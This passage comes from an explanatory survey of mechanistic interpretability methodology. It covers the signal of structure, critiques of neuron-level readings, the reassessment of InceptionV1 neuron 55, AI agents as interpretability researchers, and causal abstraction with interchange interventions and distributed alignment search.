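Measuring a metric precisely also does not help if the metric does not track the property of interest. Olah and Jermyn criticize papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some property, and then measure it very carefully, with error bars. They also describe a mistake by their own team, which was training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The team tried a new penalty based on the tanh function to keep the number of active features low. The summary statistics looked promising, and the team did not discover that they were misleading until it read through the features themselves.

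### The signal of structure

Qualitative work has no equivalent of a significance test, so Olah and Jermyn propose a substitute, which they call the signal of structure. An observation has this signal if it contains a pattern that could only come from the object under study, not from the measurement or any other source. The cells Robert Hooke saw through a microscope in the seventeenth century formed a pattern too regular to be noise and too intricate to be a flaw in the lens. Their example from neural networks is InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Some of its neurons respond to curved edges at particular angles, and the weights between these curve detectors form a pattern too orderly to have arisen by chance.

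A significance test compares a stated hypothesis with chance, but the signal of structure can reject chance without one, which makes it useful for exploration. It also remains good evidence despite a good deal of selective reporting. Hooke could have looked at hundreds of dull specimens without reporting them, and the cells he saw would still have been real.

Ruling out other sources of structure, as the definition requires, is harder than ruling out chance. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision, look highly structured, but much of that structure comes from the original image. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge this and say that such cases need a separate argument or experiment. Such an experiment had already been done. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes work in which researchers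 scrambled a network's weights and found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Recognizing a signal of structure can therefore require a control experiment, and a researcher impressed by a picture may not see the need for one.

Even a real pattern may be open to several interpretations. Olah and Jermyn say that people could argue over what the curve detectors' weights mean, but that something is clearly there. The signal of structure therefore supports the claim that a pattern exists, but claims about its effect and role need other evidence. Olah and Jermyn also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research".

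### What strict tests cost

Other reasons for exploring first are practical. Nanda's *How I think about my research process* (2025) divides a project into stages, and *My research process*, from the same series, gives each stage a goal. In ideation, researchers choose a problem. In exploration, they gather information about it. In understanding, they look for enough evidence to convince themselves of a few key hypotheses, and in distillation, they turn the result into a well-supported account for others. Nanda thinks many beginners go wrong by expecting clear hypotheses at the start. He advises newcomers to work in sprints of one or two weeks and change projects after each sprint unless the current project is going very well.

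Exploring first suits a field where researchers can quickly try something, look at the result and try something else. A long formal test wastes a sprint if a second look would have ruled out the idea. Nanda's scheme postpones testing but still requires it. He also warns that many research insights are false by default, so a project that stops after exploration will often end with a false one. In his later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he favours using objective tasks to check whether insights are true.

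Writing a hypothesis precisely enough to test is work in itself. Leavitt and Morcos take one idea about feature-selective neurons (those that respond mainly to one kind of input) through four versions:

1. Very weak: these neurons are the foundation of how the network functions. Nobody can say what would refute this.
2. Weak: if selectivity is important, such neurons should exist. This could turn out false, but there is no baseline for how many would exist by chance.
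3. Average: if selectivity in single neurons is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating these neurons should reduce accuracy.
4. Strong: ablating neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective they are. If the network relies more on curve information spread across many neurons, removing that shared direction should do more damage.

The first version takes a minute to write. The fourth requires a measure of selectivity, a set of images with known curves, two kinds of ablation and a comparison between them. A test of a whole circuit requires even more, because the researcher has to say what every component does.

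The number of possible experiments also grows quickly with the number of components. With *n* components there are *n* single ablations, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ablations of pairs, and 2^*n* subsets. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, there are 144 single ablations, 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10^43 subsets. Each ablation has to be repeated over many prompts, so even a strict study can test only a sample of them.

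Figures for human time are rarer. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had people check finished interpretability projects against a list of questions. The checks included running the code and trying the findings in a new setting, and took 2.2 hours on average. That is short compared with the months a project can take, but may be too long for a reviewer with many papers. Bai and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and that reviewers often lack the time or resources to run a paper's code even when it is available. They fear that reviewers end up judging how appealing a paper's story is.

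Olah and Jermyn see a different pressure, toward standard plots of standard statistics. These are easy to defend because a researcher who presents them is, at worst, still recognisably doing science. A paper with a good story and a tidy line plot can satisfy both pressures without testing its main claim.

One remedy is to publish early results and label them as preliminary. Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat the short notes in its *Circuits Updates* series like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In one such note, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

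### The critics

Leavitt and Morcos accept intuition as a starting point but object to researchers who stop there. They think attractive pictures make stopping there more likely, and they advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

Their main evidence on single neurons comes from work on class selectivity, the degree to which a neuron responds more to some categories of image than to others. In one ablation study, networks with more selective neurons did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse, although many researchers had assumed that such neurons were especially important. Because ablation removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it in place, Leavitt and Morcos also trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity. These networks performed about as well as ordinary ones, and in some cases better, which suggests that networks do not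 need selective neurons even though such neurons are real and easy to find.

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper similarly criticized papers on image models for tending to show their clearest examples, when the pictures for randomly chosen neurons in a deep layer were much murkier. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* repeats the complaint. Casper also pointed out that a network has so many neurons and weights that a researcher can always find some that seem to belong together, and that the papers did not correct for the number of candidates. He wanted exploratory work to continue, but to be clearly labeled and take up a smaller share of the field's effort. He thought researchers should judge an explanation by its uses, such as predicting how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

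The signal of structure partly answers these criticisms, because one striking example is enough to show that a pattern exists. It does not resolve Casper's complaint about typicality, since one interpretable neuron is not evidence that the rest are interpretable. Leavitt and Morcos's objection about function also remains, because a striking pattern may serve no function in the network. The two sides are closer on quantification than they seem. Leavitt and Morcos want numbers because visual inspection invites bias, whereas Olah and Jermyn distrust numbers whose meaning nobody has checked. A researcher can meet both demands by first looking at the data and then measuring something that this inspection has shown to be meaningful.

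### A famous neuron, read again

In October 2026, one of the field's founding examples was reconsidered: neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It had become the standard example of polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features in overlapping combinations of neurons, which does little harm if the features rarely occur together. As late as 2022, Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network. The hypothesis still shaped the field's methods, because if neurons mix unrelated features, researchers first need a tool such as an SAE to separate them.

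In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence. He helped write the 2020 paper that made the example famous, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He presents the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis. A Chinese press report, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes the new reading of neuron 55. The old method generated an image that excited the neuron as much as possible, and such images tended to include whiskers and fur because the training data contained so many animals. The new method keeps the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looks at what suppresses it. On this reading, the neuron detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a flame and the spray from a fireboat all excite it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

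Casper had discussed what appears to be the same neuron in 2023. He said that the neuron responding to several unrelated things was a good hypothesis, but that the pictures did not establish it. If Cammarata is right, this caution was justified. The fireboat is useful evidence because neither cats nor cars would explain it. But a list of fitting examples is still exploratory evidence, and simple drawings would test the V-shape account more strictly. If the account is correct, a bare V should excite the neuron and a round-faced cat should not.

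The second revision has more causal support. The 2020 paper showed a car feature that appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata says this was the only such circuit he saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another. His team had AI agents trace and ablate the connections. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, and Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses the car information supposedly stored there. The superposition account requires such a neuron, so its absence counts against that account. A general theory had been based partly on one selected example, which is what the critics had warned about.

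Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. According to 高, he cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons covered a broader category, with one replacing about ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features together, each neuron should have responded to a mix of them instead. This was a proper test because the two accounts predicted different results, but it was a mild one because superposition is supposed to work for features that seldom occur together, and curves and circles appear together in nearly every photograph.

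In a modernised version of the network, of the same size and trained on the same data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model, he classed about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) as having one main job, another 7 per cent as having two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent as not yet understood. An earlier project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in 2023. He says the new percentages depend on how weak an activation the researcher counts and on what qualifies as "one thing", and asks readers to treat them as a rough pointer.

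Cammarata explains most remaining mixtures by recursive generalization, in which a neuron repeatedly adds new meanings related to ones it already has. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 gives an imagined case that runs from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in a field of flowers and finally broccoli. This is the weakest part of the argument, because with enough steps a path like this can connect almost any two things, so a plausible path is weak evidence. The account could be tested by using it to predict the order in which a neuron acquires its meanings during training, and by checking whether raters who don't know which meanings share a neuron can tell real groups from shuffled ones. Cammarata has taken a first step by watching neurons grow over training.

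### Measuring the claim

Goodfire followed the essay with a more quantitative study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They examine Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Tigges and colleagues name three ways the case for neurons could fail. Neurons might have no identifiable roles, they might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs to describe briefly, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires.

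The study first kept only the strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, which raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9 per cent. It then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and sorted the neuron's activity into "modes", or distinct computational functions. Most neurons had a single or dominant mode, although some were truly polysemantic. The study also included random directions in activation space as a baseline, which can show whether the method finds tidy roles everywhere.

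AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each, and a second model used the descriptions to make predictions. Three of the tests were:

- **Detection.** The judge model said whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy against random text. This is a fairly easy comparison. A neuron for Colorado with the vague description "American places" would probably pass.
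- **Simulation.** The judge guessed the neuron's activation token by token in the range where it fires strongly. Substituting the guesses for the real values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This is harder to pass, because the guesses have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use.
- **Synthesis.** A model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive, but covers only the top of a neuron's range. Images made to excite a neuron as much as possible are what misled researchers about neuron 55.

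This is much closer to what Leavitt and Morcos asked for than the essay was. However, Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, so independent checks are valuable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. They fixed the allowed rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9 per cent and counted how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number of neurons nevertheless rose in every family.

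| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

They also found that Goodfire's headline figure left out one expert that is always active. Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons with that expert included and 7.8 per cent without it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this was also true of Goodfire's model.

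These results are consistent with single neurons being readable, but they show that a computation can be too large to understand even when each neuron in it is readable, since nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for one token of text. An explanation of one narrow behaviour might need far fewer neurons, because the loss covers everything the model predicts. Nobody has independently tested the 90 per cent figure yet, and inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of it.

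Further support came in November 2026 from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for Saint John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. Judged only by what makes it fire, it would look polysemantic. When they switched neurons off to test such readings, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. In practical tests reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less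 well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Readable neurons also do not rule out superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity and superposition are different, since a neuron can respond to several features without superposition, for example when each feature has its own direction but the directions do not line up with the neurons. There may also be features that researchers miss when they look only at single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs on the same image model and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and that filled gaps in the known set of angles. The evidence for studying neurons directly is good and growing, but there is much weaker evidence that researchers can do without every other unit of analysis.

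### AI agents as researchers

Cammarata wants researchers to run experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents doing the labour that has kept strict tests rare. That scale is necessary because models have so many neurons. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million, so ablating each one once on a single prompt would take that many runs, and ablating every pair would take nearly 900 billion.

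*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, that received components of six published circuits and had to explain what each component did. In each round, the agent read the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Its explanations matched the published ones about as well as those from a simpler system, in which the same model saw a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

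An agent that works like this can also generate false findings quickly. At three to five hypotheses a round, it may test 14 to 22 hypotheses about a single component. If all are false and each independently has a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 51 per cent for 14 hypotheses (1 − 0.95^14) and 68 per cent for 22 (1 − 0.95^22). Real hypotheses are not independent, since later ones refine earlier ones, but the problem remains if the agent reports only its final answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, gives several reasons to distrust these systems' papers, including results selected after many attempts, weak baselines and runs that nobody can reproduce.

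The agent's evidence may also matter less than it appears to. In one experiment, the researchers mixed the agent's results with scrambled ones. The agent's score on the IOI circuit hardly changed until more than 70 per cent of the mixture was noise. Either the agent can find a pattern in very noisy data or it was partly remembering the published answer, and the experiment does not show which.

Agents have nevertheless exposed mistakes in human work. Researchers had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the team checked 150 new texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. They also built an automatic test that needs no human answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The team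 scored groupings of IOI heads from −1 to 1 by how well they fit the results of these exchanges. Random groups scored −0.28, the published groups scored 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. The agent had found some of the structure, but less than the human researchers had.

Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools, such as models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not clearly helped interpretability agents. Some agents work only from the behaviour of the model they study.

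The most encouraging results come from agents that check finished research. Bai and colleagues built one that reads a project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce its results and tests whether the findings hold in a new setting. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by agents and 10 by humans. Human checkers found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. It ran three times on each project, and a failure in any run counted, which makes it more likely to report problems. The human checkers, who were members of the research team, rated its judgements at over 4.7 out of 5. More than 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, although many of these were mundane, such as missing packages.

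In one project, a research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's scores and the model's. The checking agent got 0.72, and found that the original figure came from only a subset of the examples. The new figure favoured the circuit, but a reader of the report could not have known that the original left out some examples. When Bai and colleagues stopped the checker from running code, or let it read only the report, its agreement with the human checkers fell from over 80 per cent to about 45 per cent.

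## Causal abstraction: when a simple causal model describes a network

Explanations in words often leave gaps. Nanda's account of the IOI circuit, for example, was incomplete about the signal that the middle heads send. Since 2021, Atticus Geiger and his colleagues have developed causal abstraction, a stricter standard. A researcher writes the explanation as a small program with explicit intermediate steps, and the theory gives an exact condition under which the program is a correct simplification of the network.

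### Networks as causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable's value from the values of others. An experimenter intervenes on a variable by replacing its rule with a fixed value and leaving every other rule unchanged.

Economists have to estimate the rules of a causal model from data, but researchers can read a neural network's rules directly, because every activation is a variable and the weights define its rule. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in this sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. However, there are too many rules for anyone to follow. To explain the network, researchers look for a second causal model that describes the same system with a few variables people understand.

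A causal model can match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. For example, a program that computes *x* + *y* and then adds *z* always gives the same output as one that computes *y* + *z* and then adds *x*, so only an intervention on the intermediate sum can distinguish them.

An intervention on the network has to correspond to one on the small model, so the researcher needs an alignment. It assigns a group of activations to each variable in the small model and translates the values of those activations into values of the variable. Activations outside every group drop out of the description. Let *L* be the network, *H* the small model, τ the translation of states and ω the translation of interventions. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that has a translation,

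τ(*L* after *i*) = *H* after ω(*i*)

A small causal model describes a network when intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the small model. Assembly code describes the computer hardware it runs on in this sense. If someone changes the bits that store a number, the machine continues exactly as the code would with the new number.

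### An example with three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network computes *S* = *x* + *y* and then outputs *S* + *z*. The alignment pairs *S* with the activation at some location *A* in the network.

The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), for which *S* is 9. If *S* takes its value from the source while everything else stays at the base, the small model predicts 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher does the same to the network by recording the activation at *A* on the source input and patching it into the run on the base input. An answer of 12 agrees with the hypothesis. If the network did not use *A*, the answer would still be 6, and if *A* carried only *x*, it would be 4 +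 2 + 3 = 9.

This procedure is called an interchange intervention. It is ordinary activation patching, except that a causal model predicts the result. The patched value always comes from a real input, a restriction that *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes as natural for neural networks.

One agreement is weak evidence. Each number in this source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so swapping in the source's sum of any two numbers raises the answer by 6. If *A* carried *y* + *z*, the patched network would also answer 12, because 1 + 11 = 12. A source of (4, 6, 9) is more informative because the predictions differ. The patched network would answer 13 if *A* carries *x* + *y*, 16 if it carries *y* + *z*, and 15 if it carries *x* + *z*.

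The full claim therefore covers every ordered pair of the 1,000 possible inputs, which makes a million pairs. If the network passes on all of them, and also on the matching test for the location that carries *z*, then the small model is an abstraction of the network. A probe might still read *z* from the activation at *A*, but the swaps would show that the network does not use the information about *z* there.

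Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these checks that agree:

IIA = swaps where the network's output matches the prediction / all swaps tested

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the check only tests whether the network gets the answer right. More generally, a network can pass without using the aligned activation whenever the swap should leave the answer unchanged. If most test pairs are of this kind, a high IIA is weak evidence that the network uses that activation.

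Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an early transformer, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined quantifiers and negations, as in "every baker eats no bread". BERT got 88 per cent right, against 46 per cent for an older type of network. The small causal models were variants of the logical procedure that had generated the correct labels. For each variable and each candidate location, the researchers tried the swap on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap worked. They found sizeable sets in BERT for almost every variable, and much smaller ones in the older network. They could read one of these variables with probes at nearly every location they tried, but swaps succeeded at only a few.

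### Learning which directions to swap

In the addition example, one location carries one variable. Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network for logical "and". Its inputs *p* and *q* are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two neurons:

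*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so its output is always correct.

Suppose a researcher guesses that *h*₁ carries *p* and *h*₂ carries *q*. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping *p* should produce "true". But the swapped *h*₁ is 0.60 and the base's *h*₂ is 0.94, so their sum is only 1.54 and the network answers "false". The guess fails because the network stores *p* and *q* along separate axes that are tilted by 20 degrees from *h*₁ and *h*₂. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and undoes the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers "true".

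Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. For a base activation *b* and a source activation *s*, the patched activation is

*h* = *R*⁻¹[(1 − *m*) ∘ *Rb* + *m* ∘ *Rs*]

where *R* is a rotation matrix, *m* is a list of zeros and ones that marks which rotated coordinates to swap, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Training adjusts *R* until the patched network gives the answers that the small model predicts. The weights of the network itself never change.

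Geiger and colleagues tested this on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two match each other exactly when the last two do. The causal model computes the two comparisons and then compares the results. DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent, while a search over groups of neurons got no higher than 60 per cent. These are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation. On untrained networks, DAS did no better than chance when the hidden layer was small, but its score rose as the layer became far larger than the input, because a big enough network contains accidental structure that DAS can exploit.

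A perfect score also did not rule out a finer explanation. In a BERT model trained on simpler sentence pairs, DAS found directions that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the researchers could split those directions almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so the model was storing the two words rather than the relation between them. The same split failed for the comparisons in the four-object task, which suggests that the network trained on that task does store whether two objects match.

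### Alpaca and the price tags

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a variant of the method, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many directions to swap. They tested it on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA language model trained to follow instructions. Alpaca had to answer "yes" if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85 per cent of the time.

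The researchers wrote four small models that all solve the task perfectly. In a typical check of the lower-limit model, the base amount might be $1.00, which is below the lower limit of its price range, and the source amount might be above its own lower limit. Copying "above the lower limit" into the base run should change the answer from "no" to "yes", because $1.00 is below the upper limit.

| Variable in the small model | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA with a learned rotation |
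|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | about 50% | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | about 50% | 86% |
| The midpoint between the limits | about 60% | 70% |
| The two limits, stored together | about 60% | 72% |

The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated because each is the highest over all the layers and positions tested, from the best of three training runs. But all four hypotheses were scored this way, and the two about limits gained 36 to 40 points over a random rotation, compared with 10 to 12 for the others.

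The transfer tests are more convincing than the main scores, because a rotation for Alpaca contains 16.8 million learned numbers, enough to fit many accidental patterns. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to the range from $2.51 to $5.51, where it scored 95 per cent. For the causal model with both limits, the score was still 83 per cent when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". They also ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights. It scored up to 69 per cent, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but fell to zero on every transfer test.

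This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the amount against the limits and uses the results. The study does not show how Alpaca works out that 3.50 is more than 1.30, because the comparison is a single step in each small model. Finding that out would require writing and testing a more detailed model.

### Work on language models since then

Researchers have since used DAS on a wider range of behaviour. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the method to how models choose pronouns. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses it to study grammar across languages. It swaps only one direction at a time, which gives the search much less freedom than the thousands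 of dimensions used for Alpaca.

A proof shows that alignments of unlimited flexibility can match any network to any algorithm, so a match alone doesn't show that the network implements the algorithm. Some of this work therefore includes extra checks. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) compares each learned set of directions with random ones, reports only how much the learned directions improve on a cruder patch, and tests whether they transfer to other types of problem.

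The most informative recent scores are low ones. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined where hypotheses fail in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma prompts listed ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked about one of them. A 2025 study by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues had tested the idea that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Li and colleagues found that swaps worked in both directions for only 24 per cent of prompt pairs. The successes clustered among questions about the first three statements and the last one, so the hypothesis is nearly right for the ends of the list but wrong for the middle. They then trained a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder to predict which new prompts belonged to the successful group, and within that group the IIA was 98 per cent.

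Li and colleagues looked for directions in Llama that carry the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and time zone. The IIA on new data was only 14.3 per cent. Some groups of cities again scored around 98 per cent, but the cities in each group shared a language, mostly English or Spanish. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so these high scores are almost no evidence that the directions carry language. Li and colleagues conclude that the search isolated the language only by losing most of the information about it.

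### What a score below 100 per cent means

Few networks trained on real tasks will satisfy the exact definition, so Geiger and colleagues add a graded version, approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses

- a measure of how similar two states are,
- a probability distribution over interventions, and
- a statistic that combines the similarities into one number.

IIA is the special case where similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average. Someone worried about rare failures could use the worst case instead. Geiger and colleagues think the right choice depends on how the explanation will be used, and that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some kinds of input.

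An IIA of 80 per cent therefore means only that the small model correctly predicts the network's output for four out of five swaps drawn in this way from these inputs, not that the hypothesis is four-fifths correct.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(*A* and *B*) or *C*", where each of the three is true half the time. They then tested the hypothesis that a certain location carries the final answer. The IIA was about 78 per cent, but their analysis showed that the location tracks only *C*. If *A*, *B* and *C* are independent, tracking *C* alone can produce a similar score. "*A* and *B*" is true a quarter of the time, so it has the same value in the base and the source in 10 of 16 cases. In those cases, swapping *C* always gives the predicted answer. In the other 6, it does so half the time. The expected IIA is therefore (10 + 3)/16, or about 81 per cent.

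A score also needs a baseline. The midpoint hypothesis for Alpaca scored 70 per cent, but a random rotation scores about 60.

The network's own mistakes can also lower the score. The small causal models proposed for Alpaca always solve the task, but Alpaca sometimes fails, so even the right hypothesis would probably score below 100 per cent. The model with both limits scored 88 per cent on problems that Alpaca got right and still scored 71 per cent on those it got wrong. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it makes mistakes.

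In their view, a score of 100 per cent would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. They also caution that a failed search does not prove that a structure is missing, because the network may store the variable in a non-linear way, or nobody may have thought of the right hypothesis. The claim about perfect scores now looks too strong. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, agreement under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even when the alignment is linear.

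### Why researchers seldom start here

To run the test, a researcher needs a complete small causal model, an alignment and a set of inputs. Each is hard to supply at the start of a project.

The small causal model has to produce an output for every input in the test and for every value its variables might receive from another input. The three-step summary of the IOI algorithm does not specify all of these outputs, and writing it as a causal model would have revealed this before any experiment. For much of what language models do, nobody can write a model this complete. A researcher could define a variable for the rhyme Claude has planned, but would also need rules for how the rest of the line follows from it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects on these grounds that the method requires researchers to propose an algorithm before studying the network, and that it works only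 for tasks with a full algorithmic specification.

The objection is somewhat too strong, because a causal model can be very coarse. Geiger and colleagues show that activation patching, ablation, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing all count as tests of causal abstraction. A model with just an input, one intermediate variable and an output is legitimate, and patching can test it in an afternoon. But the hypothesis is then only that the effect of the input passes through a certain place in the network. The test becomes demanding when the hypothesis also specifies what the network computes there, which a researcher who is still exploring doesn't yet know.

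DAS makes the alignment easier to find, but it needs a hypothesis first. It learns from the small model's predicted answers, so whenever the hypothesis changes, researchers must generate new predictions and train new rotations at every layer and position of interest. In an exploratory sprint of a week or two, the hypothesis may change every day.

The result covers only the kinds of inputs tested. Wu and colleagues used only price ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made too many errors on others, so their scores apply only within those limits. The number of possible swaps also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Geiger and colleagues built a four-object network by hand with only three kinds of object, which gives 81 inputs. There are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and 531,441 if the two comparisons take their values from different sources. They could check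 them all by computer, but with realistic text researchers must rely on a sample. The IIA is then an estimate with a margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistical methods for evaluating such causal claims that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops testing.

The greatest obstacle to using causal abstraction early on may be that failure is hard to interpret. During exploration, a researcher learns something even from a patch that has no effect at some layer. But a low IIA could mean that the algorithm is wrong, that the location is wrong, that the variable is not stored along straight directions, or that the training of the rotation got stuck. A researcher testing a first guess usually can't work out which without first narrowing down the possibilities.

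Two approaches partly get around this. Li and colleagues used failures to improve a hypothesis in the logic task. They began with a model that had only the final answer as a variable, examined which inputs the swaps failed on, and added the variable that separated failures from successes. Repeating this recovered the whole structure and showed that the network computes "(*A* and *B*) or *C*" and not the equivalent "(*A* or *C*) and (*B* or *C*)". They have done this only for a toy task, and they say that hypotheses with several interacting variables may be much harder. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) instead uses interchange interventions during training, so that the network learns to follow a causal model chosen beforehand. This avoids the search for an algorithm, but it doesn't help with a network that is already trained.

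## Causal scrubbing: the test, its results and its use as a standard

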